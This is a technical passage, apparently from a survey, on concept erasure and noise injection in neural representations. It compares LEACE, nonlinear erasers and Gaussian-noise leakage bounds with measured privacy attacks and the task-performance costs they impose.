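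### Squared distortion

A simple measure of damage is squared distortion, the average squared distance between the original and released representations. Let v be the variance of H along the concept direction, including variation within each class. For now, we assume that the component of H along this direction is uncorrelated with the rest of H.

Deletion replaces the component with its mean, which costs v. Raw noise of variance σ² costs σ². A designer can also rescale the noisy component, by multiplying its deviation from the mean by a factor a. The distortion is then (1−a)²v + a²σ². It is smallest at a = v/(v + σ²), where it equals

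vσ²/(v + σ²).

This distortion is always less than v. Rescaling does not change the leakage, because anyone can undo it. As the budget shrinks to zero, the noise grows without limit, the factor a goes to zero, and the distortion approaches v, so deletion is the limiting case of rescaled noise.

The class means are again at ±1, the within-class variance is 4 and the between-class variance is 1, so v = 5. The noise-sizing formula from the one-direction model gives the second column.

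| Leakage budget | Distortion, raw noise | Distortion, rescaled noise | Accuracy of an attacker who knows the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deletion) | – | 5 | 50% |
| 0.005 nats (0.007 bits) | 99.5 | 4.8 | 54% |
| 0.05 nats (0.072 bits) | 9.5 | 3.3 | 63% |
| 0.091 nats (0.13 bits) | 5 | 2.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 nats (0.29 bits) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 76% |

Raw noise beats deletion only when the budget exceeds about 0.13 bits. This figure is calculated from the formulas, not measured on a network.

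They also depend on the designer adding noise only along the concept direction. Under the one-direction model, adding equal noise in every direction distorts the representation far more than deletion does. If the other 767 activations each have variance 1, the total variance is 772, and deletion causes a mean squared error of 5. Noise of variance 9.5 in every direction causes an error of about 7,300, or 697 after rescaling, which is 90% of the total variance.

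If the component along the concept direction is correlated with other activations, deletion can cause a distortion smaller than v. Suppose one activation is a coin toss of ±1, and a second is the sum of that toss and another toss that encodes the concept. Setting the second activation to zero causes a distortion of 2. LEACE replaces it with the first activation, which causes a distortion of only 1. In general, LEACE's distortion is the part of the variance along the concept direction that the perpendicular directions cannot predict. If this part is c, adding noise and then applying the best linear reconstruction causes a distortion of cσ²/(c + σ²), which is still less than c.

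### Distortion and task loss

Adding noise can cause more squared distortion than deleting the concept direction without causing more task loss. The noise lies entirely along that direction, so deleting the direction from the noisy representation gives exactly what deleting it from the original would have given. A recipient who trains a new classifier can therefore do at least as well with the noisy version as with deletion. Raw and rescaled noise are equally useful to that recipient, because the classifier can learn to rescale the noisy component. A frozen model cannot adapt, so the size of the disturbance matters more for it.

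Adding noise instead of deleting the direction helps the recipient only if the task uses information along that direction. In the example with v = 5 and a budget of 0.05 nats, the noisy component still explains 28% of the within-class variance along the direction, whereas deletion leaves none. If the task doesn't use that information, adding noise leaks 0.05 nats for no benefit.

A 2023 experiment shows that the number of deleted directions is a poor predictor of task loss. *LEACE* reports removing the linear information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. For LLaMA-7B, this raised the loss in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Another eraser, which ignores correlations between activations, raised it to 3.24. In the same paper, removing gender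 from BERT embeddings of the biographies lowered a profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% after refitting.

### The limits of perfect and relaxed erasure

Squared distortion counts all changes of the same size equally. Information theory gives a different measure of what erasure has to destroy. Let H′ be the released representation, computed from H alone, and suppose it reveals nothing about Z. Then

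I(H′; H) = I(H′; Z) + I(H′; H | Z) = I(H′; H | Z) ≤ ent(H | Z),

where ent is now the ordinary entropy of a variable with finitely many values. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* takes this as the ceiling on how much a perfect eraser can keep. If H determines a balanced binary concept, the ceiling is one bit below the entropy of H, so perfect erasure could in principle be very cheap.

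Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely representations, 512 from women and 512 from men. The designer pairs each woman's representation with a different man's and releases only the pair's number. The release carries 9 of the original 10 bits, which is the most it can carry without revealing anything about gender.

The pairing works because the two classes have the same probabilities up to a relabelling. If one class has two equally likely points and the other has points with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, no one-to-one map can make them match, so the paper's eraser uses a random map. For example, it could send the 3/4 point to the first output two thirds of the time and to the second otherwise, and always send the 1/4 point to the second. Both classes then produce each output half the time. This still hides the concept perfectly but loses more of the other information. Finding the best random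 map is NP-hard, although a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of it for a given pair of distributions. The paper leaves open how to choose the best common output distribution.

When some leakage is acceptable, the relevant quantity is the smallest leakage ε(u) among releases that keep at least u bits about H. The paper gives limits on this curve, which come from earlier work by Calmon and others:

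max(0, u − ent(H | Z)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(Z; H)/ent(H).

In the example with 1,024 representations, the smallest possible leakage when keeping 9.5 bits is between 0.5 and 0.95 bits. One release always gives the number of the pair and adds the gender half the time, which leaks 0.5 bits. Another gives the complete representation 95% of the time and nothing otherwise, which leaks 0.95 bits. Both keep 9.5 bits, but the first discards only information about the concept.

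The paper's discussion calls the upper line the minimum leakage, but its lemma shows only that the minimum is no higher than that line. The paper also leaves the design of erasers that reach the curve to future work. Gaussian noise is one way to get a proven leakage above zero, though nothing shows it is the best.

The theorems assume finitely many representations, with known probabilities and no overlap between the classes. With real embeddings, a designer has only samples, so in tests that removed information about religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments, the paper estimated the class distributions and used a classifier to measure how much still leaked. By that measure, its method leaked less than earlier nonlinear erasers that kept the embeddings about as useful.

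#### Knowing the class of each input

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the matching idea to continuous representations. For each concept class separately, the method repeatedly rotates the data and reshapes each coordinate into a standard normal distribution. After enough rounds, both classes have the same distribution. Since every step is invertible within a class, the method loses nothing else about the input.

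In the one-direction example, such a map only has to subtract each input's class mean. This produces a distortion of 1, compared with 3.3 for rescaled noise and 5 for deletion, and leaks nothing. But the designer needs the class of every input and has to predict it for new ones.

Saillenfest shows that prediction errors add a positive penalty at every step, which keeps the classes from converging exactly to the standard normal distribution. Erasure only requires the two classes to match each other, but prediction errors mean that even this isn't guaranteed. A lot of information can remain when the classes overlap. Suppose the designer in the example predicts the class from the sign of the component and subtracts the corresponding mean. The prediction is wrong for 31% of inputs, and the best attacker's accuracy falls only from 69% to 65%. Modern embeddings often separate concepts much better,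 so errors may be rare in practice, but even then the method has no proven limit on the remaining leakage.

### When the task and the concept are associated

Some loss is unavoidable with any method if the task label is informative about the concept. Let β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0), and assume β > 0. Let Ŷ be any prediction of Y from the released representation.

1. Within each concept class, the error rate of Ŷ is at least the difference between how often Y is 1 and how often Ŷ is 1.
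2. Adding the two classes, the error rates sum to at least β − [P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0)].
3. For a balanced concept and a leakage of I nats, the difference in brackets is at most √(2I), by the Pinsker bound used earlier.

Hence, as long as β exceeds √(2I),

task accuracy ≤ 1 − (β − √(2I))/2.

If Y and Z agree for 90% of inputs, β is 0.8. Perfect erasure of Z then limits every recipient to 60% accuracy on Y, even if the original representation determined Y exactly. A leakage budget of 0.005 nats raises the limit to 65%, and 0.05 nats raises it to 76%. The limit is the same for noise, deletion and any nonlinear eraser.

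A designer can avoid this drawback by limiting only what the representation reveals about Z beyond what Y already reveals. But this goal conflicts with making the representation independent of Z, and not only for linear probes. He and colleagues also prove that if Y and Z are associated, a release that is completely independent of Z and still carries information about Y must reveal something about Z among examples with the same Y. An attacker who knows Y can use that information, as in the exclusive-or example.

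#### What LEACE costs in chest radiographs

In a November 2026 study, He and colleagues measured this conflict on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. As before, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the hidden attribute was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one, so β was 0.77.

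The table compares LEACE with its task-conditional variant, TC-LEACE, which removes up to two directions instead of one. TC-LEACE needs both labels for fitting but neither for release. The values are AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs.

| Measured on new patients | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
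| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, attacker who knows the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, attacker who sees only the embedding | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE lowered the AUROC of linear recipients by 0.176, and TC-LEACE reduced that loss by 76%. Neither method came close to stopping the attacker who knew the diagnosis. The attacker without the diagnosis did better after TC-LEACE, because that method is designed to keep the information about the tube that the diagnosis provides.

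LEACE harms task performance mostly because it forces any linear score for the task to have the same average among patients with and without a tube. Patients with a tube usually have a collapsed lung, so their scores would normally be higher. To equalise the averages, LEACE must lower their scores relative to patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. If d is the difference in average score between sick and healthy patients within each group, the shift is βd, or 77% of d here. Before erasure, the linear probe detected collapsed lungs better in patients with a tube than in patients without one, by 0.063 in AUROC. After LEACE, it detected them worse in patients with a tube, by 0.194.

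A data holder can also use this reasoning to estimate the loss before erasing anything. Suppose scores are normally distributed in each group and d is two standard deviations. A sick patient then scores higher than a healthy patient from the same group 92% of the time. After the shift, this falls to 63% when only the sick patient has a tube and rises to 99% when only the healthy patient does. The first kind of pair is more common, so overall performance falls. For the radiographs, the estimated loss on pairs from different groups was 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128.

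#### Weaker associations

In the celebrity photographs, β ranged from almost 0 to 0.684 across the 85 attribute pairs, and the losses were much smaller. For linear probes, LEACE's loss on pairs of people from different attribute groups averaged 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the encoder. The average was 0.031 to 0.039 for the one-third of attribute pairs with the strongest association. For neural-network probes, the average was below 0.002. But LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the attackers' advantage over chance within task classes.

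TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear loss when the labels were strongly associated. When the association was weakest, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes an extra direction. Its average improvement across all 85 pairs did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance, so the results support TC-LEACE only for strongly associated labels.

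They also tested an earlier defence for medical embeddings, which uses each patient's true attribute and subtracts the fitted difference between the groups. This is the class-mean correction from the one-direction example, and it increased the leakage. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural-network attacker's AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for a second medical encoder. The difference between patients with and without a tube is largely a difference between sick and healthy patients. Subtracting it from the embeddings of everyone with a tube moves them away from those of other patients with the same diagnosis, which helps the attacker detect the tube.

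### What nonlinear erasers cost

Nonlinear erasers try to remove everything that a neural-network attacker could use. In Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues train a series of encoders to reduce a kernel measure of dependence between the representation and the concept. The measure adds up squared correlations between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the concept, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only if the two are independent. After each round, they record task accuracy and the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes for the concept, which gives a curve of task accuracy against protection.

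On fine-tuned BERT embeddings, Obliviator brought probe accuracy close to chance on three datasets, while the best earlier method left it 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Erasure reduced task accuracy less for more capable models. When Obliviator could use the profession labels, it brought gender prediction from DeepSeek embeddings of the biographies close to chance with only a small loss in profession accuracy.

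Sentiment accuracy fell further when Akbari and colleagues made the data more skewed. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, and the hidden attribute was the author's race, inferred from dialect. They attribute the larger drop to a biased estimate of the dependence. Another possible reason is the accuracy limit above. With equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, β is 0.6, so perfect erasure would limit sentiment accuracy to 70% on data with the same skew.

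Simai and colleagues further reduced the damage to other information in October 2026. Their encoder produces the erased representation, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from it and the concept label. The training loss combines the rebuilding error with the same kind of dependence measure as in Obliviator. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can drop the concept without making the rebuilding harder. If rebuilding is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the concept, the method keeps ent(H | Z), the most information that perfect erasure can keep.

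On BERT embeddings of the biographies, with gender probes at about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, the new method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept it at about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. On DeepSeek embeddings, with gender probes at about 57%, the new method kept profession accuracy at 76%, compared with 50% to 70% for Obliviator. So part of the large loss in profession accuracy in the earlier results came from the eraser rather than the data.

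A third approach adjusts the strength of erasure by changing how many dimensions it keeps. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions. The number of dimensions plays the same role as the noise level in a Gaussian channel, but no formula relates that number to the leakage.

#### Proven bounds and tested probes

A representation's resistance to the probes that the developers tried does not bound how much it reveals about a concept, and neither does a kernel measure of dependence estimated from samples. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence has a smooth structure. In the earlier example with 10¹² randomly labelled stripes, the representation determines the concept, but their estimate would be near zero.

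| Method | What is proven about leakage | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the concept direction | Zero leakage | A residual independent of the concept |
| Gaussian noise along the direction | At most ½ ln(1 + SNR) | The same independence |
| Clipping and Gaussian noise in all directions | At most r²/(2σ²) | Only fresh, secret noise |
| LEACE | No linear probe beats a constant guess | Holds on the fitting data |
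| TC-LEACE | The same within each task class | Holds on the fitting data |
| *Fundamental Limits* | Zero leakage | Known class distributions |
| Saillenfest | Zero leakage in the limit | A perfect predictor of the class |
| Simai and colleagues | Zero leakage with maximum retention | Exact independence and reconstruction |
| Akbari and colleagues | No bound for the trained eraser | – |
| *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* | No bound for the trained projection | – |

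*LEACE* conjectures that stopping every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. A representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to find it before removing it. Adding Gaussian noise doesn't require finding the concept, because the noise blurs everything below a certain scale, including any information the task needs at that scale.

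A designer can also add noise to the output of a nonlinear eraser. The clipping bound applies unchanged because that output is another representation. If the eraser has brought the two classes close together, the Wasserstein bound requires little noise, but it is hard to measure how close they are. This measurement is much easier when the eraser keeps only a few dimensions than in 768 dimensions.

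## Measured losses of performance

When the noise is small, the curvature of the loss predicts how much performance a model loses. Let ℓ(h) be the loss of the rest of the network when it receives the representation h, and let K be the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ at h. For a noise vector N,

ℓ(h + N) ≈ ℓ(h) + Nᵀ∇ℓ(h) + ½ NᵀKN.

The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. The average of NᵀKN is tr(KΣ), where Σ is the noise covariance. Hence

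expected extra loss ≈ ½ tr(KΣ).

*Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (2019) derives this for equal noise in every direction, and *PRISM* (2026) applies it to noise in the token embeddings of language models.

Noise raises the loss only slightly in directions where the loss is flat. If all the noise lies along the concept gap Δ and the one-direction formula sets its size for a small budget of ε nats, the predicted extra loss is p(1−p) ΔᵀKΔ/(4ε), so halving the budget doubles the extra loss.

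*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) simplifies K for noise in hidden layers. It keeps two factors, the sensitivity of the network's outputs to the activations and the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. It drops the curvature of the later layers. In this approximation, noise increases the loss only if it changes the outputs.

### Where the small-noise prediction fails

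The prediction uses the curvature at the original representation, but strict budgets require so much noise that the representation moves far from that point. With class means at ±1 and a budget of 0.005 nats, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, five times the distance between the means.

*Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) adds a σ⁴ term to the expansion. For a single variable with Gaussian noise, this term is σ⁴/8 times the fourth derivative of the loss. The added term improves the prediction for small noise but makes it much worse for large noise.

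Suppose a binary classifier has loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the score m is positive when the classifier is right. Without noise, a confident example with m = 4 has a loss of 0.018 nats.

| Noise in the score (standard deviation) | Predicted extra loss | Prediction with the σ⁴ term | Actual extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 20.6 | 2.3 |

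The formula also doesn't predict accuracy, because the number of errors doesn't change until the noise pushes an example across a decision boundary. *Caliber* (2026), which adds Gaussian noise to a model's final scores to make the model harder to copy, finds that accuracy follows a logistic curve in the ratio of the noise to the margin between the top scores. With two classes and a margin of 4, the prediction stays the same 99.8% of the time when the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 1, but only 76% of the time when it is 4. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly constant over a wide range of noise levels and then fall quickly.

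### Noise in small image classifiers

The MNIST networks of Goldfeld and colleagues show such a drop. These convolutional networks have three tanh layers, the last with 128 neurons, and noise of standard deviation β is added after each layer. The table below gives the number of errors on 10,000 validation images, averaged over eight training runs. The last column gives the most information that the 128 noisy neurons can carry.

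| Noise β during training | Errors | Capacity of the 128-neuron layer, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 50 | 553 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 426 |
| 0.2 | 86 | 301 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 149 |

The capacities follow from the one-dimensional formula. The average square of a tanh output is at most 1, so one neuron carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/β²) bits. At β = 0.5 this is 1.16 bits, or 149 bits for the layer. A binary concept contains at most one bit and the identity of a digit 3.3, so the limits at these noise levels don't restrict how much the activations can reveal about either. Reducing the layer's limit to one bit would take β ≈ 9.6, 19 times the level at which the network already misclassifies more than a fifth of the digits.

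The validation runs had no noise, so the 2,200 errors measure how badly the noise disrupted training. The number of errors varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 520.

The bound for one concept can be much lower than the capacity of the whole layer, but at tolerable noise levels it is useful only for concepts that barely shift the activations. Suppose a balanced concept shifts each of the 128 neurons by 0.01 and has no other effect. The concept gap has length 0.11, and at β = 0.1 the one-direction bound is 0.20 bits. If the shift is 0.1 per neuron, the bound exceeds one bit and is useless.

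### Bounds on reconstruction

Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds*, studied a different kind of guarantee at Meta. They added Gaussian noise to the features that an image classifier computes just before its final layer, and asked how accurately anyone could reconstruct the image. Suppose that changing the input by a vector δ changes the features by a vector v. Then any unbiased estimator of the k-th input value has a variance of at least

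δₖ² / (exp(‖v‖²/σ²) − 1).

If two images give almost the same features, the noise makes them hard to tell apart, so no estimator can be accurate for both. For example, if changing a pixel by 0.5 moves the features by σ, any unbiased estimate of that pixel has a standard deviation of at least 0.38.

The bound is valid for any δ, but a poor choice makes it weak. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore searched for large changes to the image that barely move the features. Their search repeatedly solves a least-squares problem using the network's derivatives. They ran it from 25 random starting points and kept the best bound.

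| Classifier | Number of features | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Protection guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 784 | 97.9% | 95.1% | Some, but easy to undo |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 70% | 50% | Close to useful |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 25,088 | 57% | 54% | Almost none |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 37,632 | 64% | 54% | Almost none |

For MNIST, the guaranteed errors are large enough to see, but most pixels are nearly black or white, so an attacker could remove much of the error by rounding. For ImageNet, the bounds don't rule out reconstructions that look identical to the originals, though such reconstructions may not be possible. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but it was 20 percentage points for CIFAR-10, which is hard to accept as small. They suggest releasing fewer features as well as adding noise,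 since all four networks produced at least as many features as there were input values to reconstruct.

Even a strong bound of this kind would not limit what the features reveal about a concept. Suppose every pixel of a 784-pixel image gets independent noise of standard deviation 1 before release, and one class of images is brighter than the other by 0.1 at every pixel. No unbiased estimate of a pixel can have a standard deviation below 1, but an attacker who averages all the pixels can identify the class up to 92% of the time, because the concept gap has length 2.8.

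The restriction to unbiased estimators also excludes attackers who use outside knowledge. An attacker who knows what faces usually look like can guess missing details, which makes the estimates biased but often more accurate.

### Removing redundant information first

A shallow network's activations contain most of the image, including details the task doesn't need, and a bound on reconstruction requires noise to hide all of it. In *InfoDecom*, Deng, Lu and Duan (2025) remove some of these details before adding noise. They tested the method on ResNet-18, with only the first convolutional layer on the user's device and the rest on a server.

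1. They split the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, convert each block into 64 frequency coefficients, and discard the low frequencies that people rely on to recognise an image. The default keeps 54 coefficients.
2. They train the network with an extra penalty that pulls the activations of different images closer together.
3. They add Gaussian noise to the activations. Its size depends on how strongly the activations respond to changes in the input, and on a target for FSInfo, an approximate measure of how much the activations reveal about the image. Lowering the target by 1 multiplies the noise's standard deviation by 2.7.

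The attacker was a neural network trained to reconstruct the image. The table shows its mean squared error for pixel values between −1 and 1, so a higher value means better protection. The target for FSInfo was −1 wherever noise was present.

| Version, on CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy | Attacker's error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| Without removing low frequencies | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
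| Without the penalty | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| Without noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

Removing the low frequencies raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points while the attacker's error stayed nearly the same, because the network then needed less noise to reach the target. But the noise raised this attacker's error by only 2%, so almost all of the measured protection came from other parts of the system.

Stronger settings gave more protection but lower accuracy. Lowering the FSInfo target from −0.5 to −2 increased the error from 0.0837 to 0.0878 and reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 68.7%. Keeping only 41 coefficients increased the error much more, to 0.150, and accuracy was 69.1%. With 32 coefficients, accuracy fell to 36%.

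Deng and colleagues rely on a proven lower bound on reconstruction error in terms of FSInfo, and they compute the noise level with approximations to save time. They define the secret as the recognisability of the image, not as an attribute such as gender. If a system recalculates the noise level for each image, the earlier bounds on concept leakage also don't apply directly, because the noise then depends on the representation, and the amount of noise could itself reveal something about the image.

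Learned noise can cost less accuracy, as with Cloak's average loss of 1.42%, but it did not come with a usable bound.

### Noise in language models

Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested noise as a baseline for their bottleneck defence. They added Gaussian noise at each of the first four layers of LLaMA-2-7B and left the model's weights unchanged. They then trained a new attacker on the noisy activations to recover the tokens of airline reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The last two columns compare the extra loss, calculated from the logarithm of the average perplexity, with the prediction of the small-noise formula fitted at σ = 0.1.

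| Noise σ | Tokens recovered | Perplexity | Extra loss, nats per token | Small-noise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 17.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 84.1% | 17.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 18.9 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 79.3% | 75.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 31.5% | 2,958 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 6,961 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

The formula underestimates the loss at σ = 0.2 by a factor of five, then overestimates it at σ = 1, when the model's predictions are already too poor to get much worse. No noise level stops the attacker from recovering most tokens while still letting the model work well. At σ = 0.2, perplexity has more than quadrupled, but the attacker still recovers almost four tokens in five. The pattern was the same for medical questions, where at σ = 0.2 the attacker recovered 88% of tokens and perplexity rose from 26 to 117.

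Another comparison in the same paper, with different starting values, shows a somewhat better trade-off. On medical text, noise of σ = 0.1 reduced token recovery from 85.1% to 68.7% and raised perplexity from 17.3 to 21.4. On court cases, the same noise reduced recovery only from 94.7% to 89.4%.

That comparison also makes the bottleneck look better than it should. It uses a new attacker's accuracy for the noise, but for the bottleneck it uses the accuracy of the attacker that the bottleneck was trained against. The paper's main results show that new attackers did better against the bottleneck than that attacker did. The following comparison with Laplace noise of scale 0.1 uses the new attackers' accuracy for the bottleneck.

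| Text | Laplace noise: tokens recovered | Laplace noise: perplexity | Bottleneck: tokens recovered | Bottleneck: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 64.9% | 75.2 | 63.4% | 90.1 |
| Medical | 61.1% | 31.5 | 53.7% | 60.1 |
| Court cases | 85.8% | 17.4 | 53.8% | 11.9 |

The bottleneck is clearly better than simple noise on court cases but has no real advantage on airline reviews. All of these figures come from attacks, and Noorbakhsh and colleagues did not calculate a leakage bound for the noise. Recovering tokens is also harder than recovering a concept. An attacker who gets most individual words wrong may still infer the writer's gender by combining weak evidence from many positions.

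Other measurements cover only one side of the trade-off, or concern a secret other than a concept. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) added Gaussian noise to GPT-2's prompt embeddings, at 5% to 40% of a reference scale. Perplexity rose by at most 1.31%, and accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, with 100 examples each, fell by at most 0.67 percentage points. The experiment was meant to check output quality, not to hide information. If the reference scale is the standard deviation of one activation, even the strongest noise lets through up to 1,100 bits per token in a model with 768 activations.

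*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) tested noise on embeddings from models of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. The attacker tried to tell whether a recording had been in the training data. For a classifier that distinguished sleep from waking with 91.3% balanced accuracy, the best noise level that kept the classifier useful lowered the attacker's AUROC only from 0.585 to 0.581. In another test, on identifying the person, strong noise lowered the AUROC to 0.512 but also lowered accuracy to 33.3%. These results also come from attacks and do not prove a bound.

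Noise levels are hard to compare across models because their activations differ in size. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) scaled the noise to the length of the first-layer activation vectors. These vectors were much longer in the StarCoder and Pythia models than in OpenLLaMA, so the same relative noise was larger in absolute terms, and those models tolerated it less well. A leakage bound depends on the noise relative to the concept gap, so neither σ alone nor σ relative to the vector length determines how well a concept is hidden.

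### Adding noise during or after training

Part of the reason for the poor trade-off in LLaMA is that the attacker was trained on noisy activations but the model's remaining layers were not. At σ = 0.2 the attacker could still recover most tokens, so the activations held most of the information that the model needed. A model fine-tuned on the noisy activations would probably have lost less performance.

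Training with noise often improves performance when the noise is off at test time. In *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, Eftekhari and Papyan (2025) reshape each activation to be closer to a normal distribution and, during training, add Gaussian noise in proportion to the activation's typical deviation from its mean. This raised a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 71.5% to 75.3%, and a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.9% to 90.4%. The networks also tolerated random noise better at test time. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports smaller gains from adding noise to hidden layers during fine-tuning. Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in three layers, scored 45.84 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 44.34 for the baseline.

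These noise levels are far below what a strict limit on leakage requires, and noise that is turned off at test time hides nothing. The MNIST result at β = 0.5 shows that training can fail when the noise is too strong.

Training with noise can also weaken the protection, because the network can learn to enlarge its activations, and doubling them halves the noise relative to the signal. Goldfeld and colleagues observed that clusters of activations can keep moving apart with ReLU neurons, which have no upper limit, while tanh neurons confine them. A designer who trains with noise therefore has to measure the concept gap again after training or clip the activations.

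Making activations Gaussian, as Eftekhari and Papyan do, helps the legitimate recipient but also raises the total information an attacker receives to the capacity bound.

### Checking a bound with probes

A probe can show that a claimed bound is wrong. The designer runs the system with its noise on and trains a probe on the noisy activations. If L is the probe's loss on new people, the earlier lower bound on leakage still applies, so a valid leakage bound must satisfy

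h(p) − L ≤ I(Z; H + N) ≤ the leakage bound.

If the left-hand side exceeds the bound by more than sampling error, either the system is faulty or one of the bound's assumptions is false. The noise might not be applied as intended, a second route might bypass it, or the concept might not lie along a single direction. In the earlier example with a correlated task label, a designer who adds noise with σ = 10 to the first activation would calculate a bound of 0.005 nats. But a probe that reads the second activation is right 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.325 nats, so at least 0.368 nats leak, over 70 times the calculated bound.

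An attack's measured success rate provides a similar check, because the PAC Privacy inequality also converts it into a lower bound on the leakage. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies this inequality to private database queries. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) calls guessing whether a record was in the training data the standard way to measure leakage empirically.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues apply the probe inequality to usefulness as well. The entropy of the next token minus the language model's loss is a lower bound on how much the activations reveal about that token. Designers can therefore measure usefulness and leakage in the same units.

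#### Weak probes and small samples

Strong noise makes it hard to train a good probe. Suppose a representation has 768 activations with a variance of 1 within each class, class means at ±1 along one direction, and noise of σ = 10 in every direction. The best possible attacker identifies the class correctly 54.0% of the time. A designer who estimates the concept direction from one noisy copy of each of 10,000 labelled examples will typically get a probe that is about 51.3% accurate, because the noise also makes the direction hard to estimate. Estimating the direction from the original representations and applying it to noisy ones raises the accuracy to about 53.8%. The designer should use this method because an attacker with the same public model can use it.

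The test set also has to be large enough to check the bound. With 10,000 people and a balanced concept, the measured accuracy has a standard error of half a percentage point. That is small enough to detect an attacker with 57% accuracy when the bound allows at most 55%, but too large to check reliably whether accuracy stays below 51%.

The designer's choice of which attack to report also matters. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) tested two attacks on a system with a proven privacy guarantee. Inverting the embeddings worked better than inferring the input in every setting, so the paper mainly reports the inversion attack.

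The probe should be run on the same data a real attacker would have. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) studied systems that encode a text as a vector, add noise and decode the result into a new text. For two of these systems, attackers could distinguish the noisy vectors of different texts almost perfectly, but the same kind of test on the rewritten texts found almost no privacy loss. The decoder had discarded much of the information, along with much of the text's usefulness. A test on the rewritten texts would therefore be a poor measure of the risk of releasing the noisy vectors.
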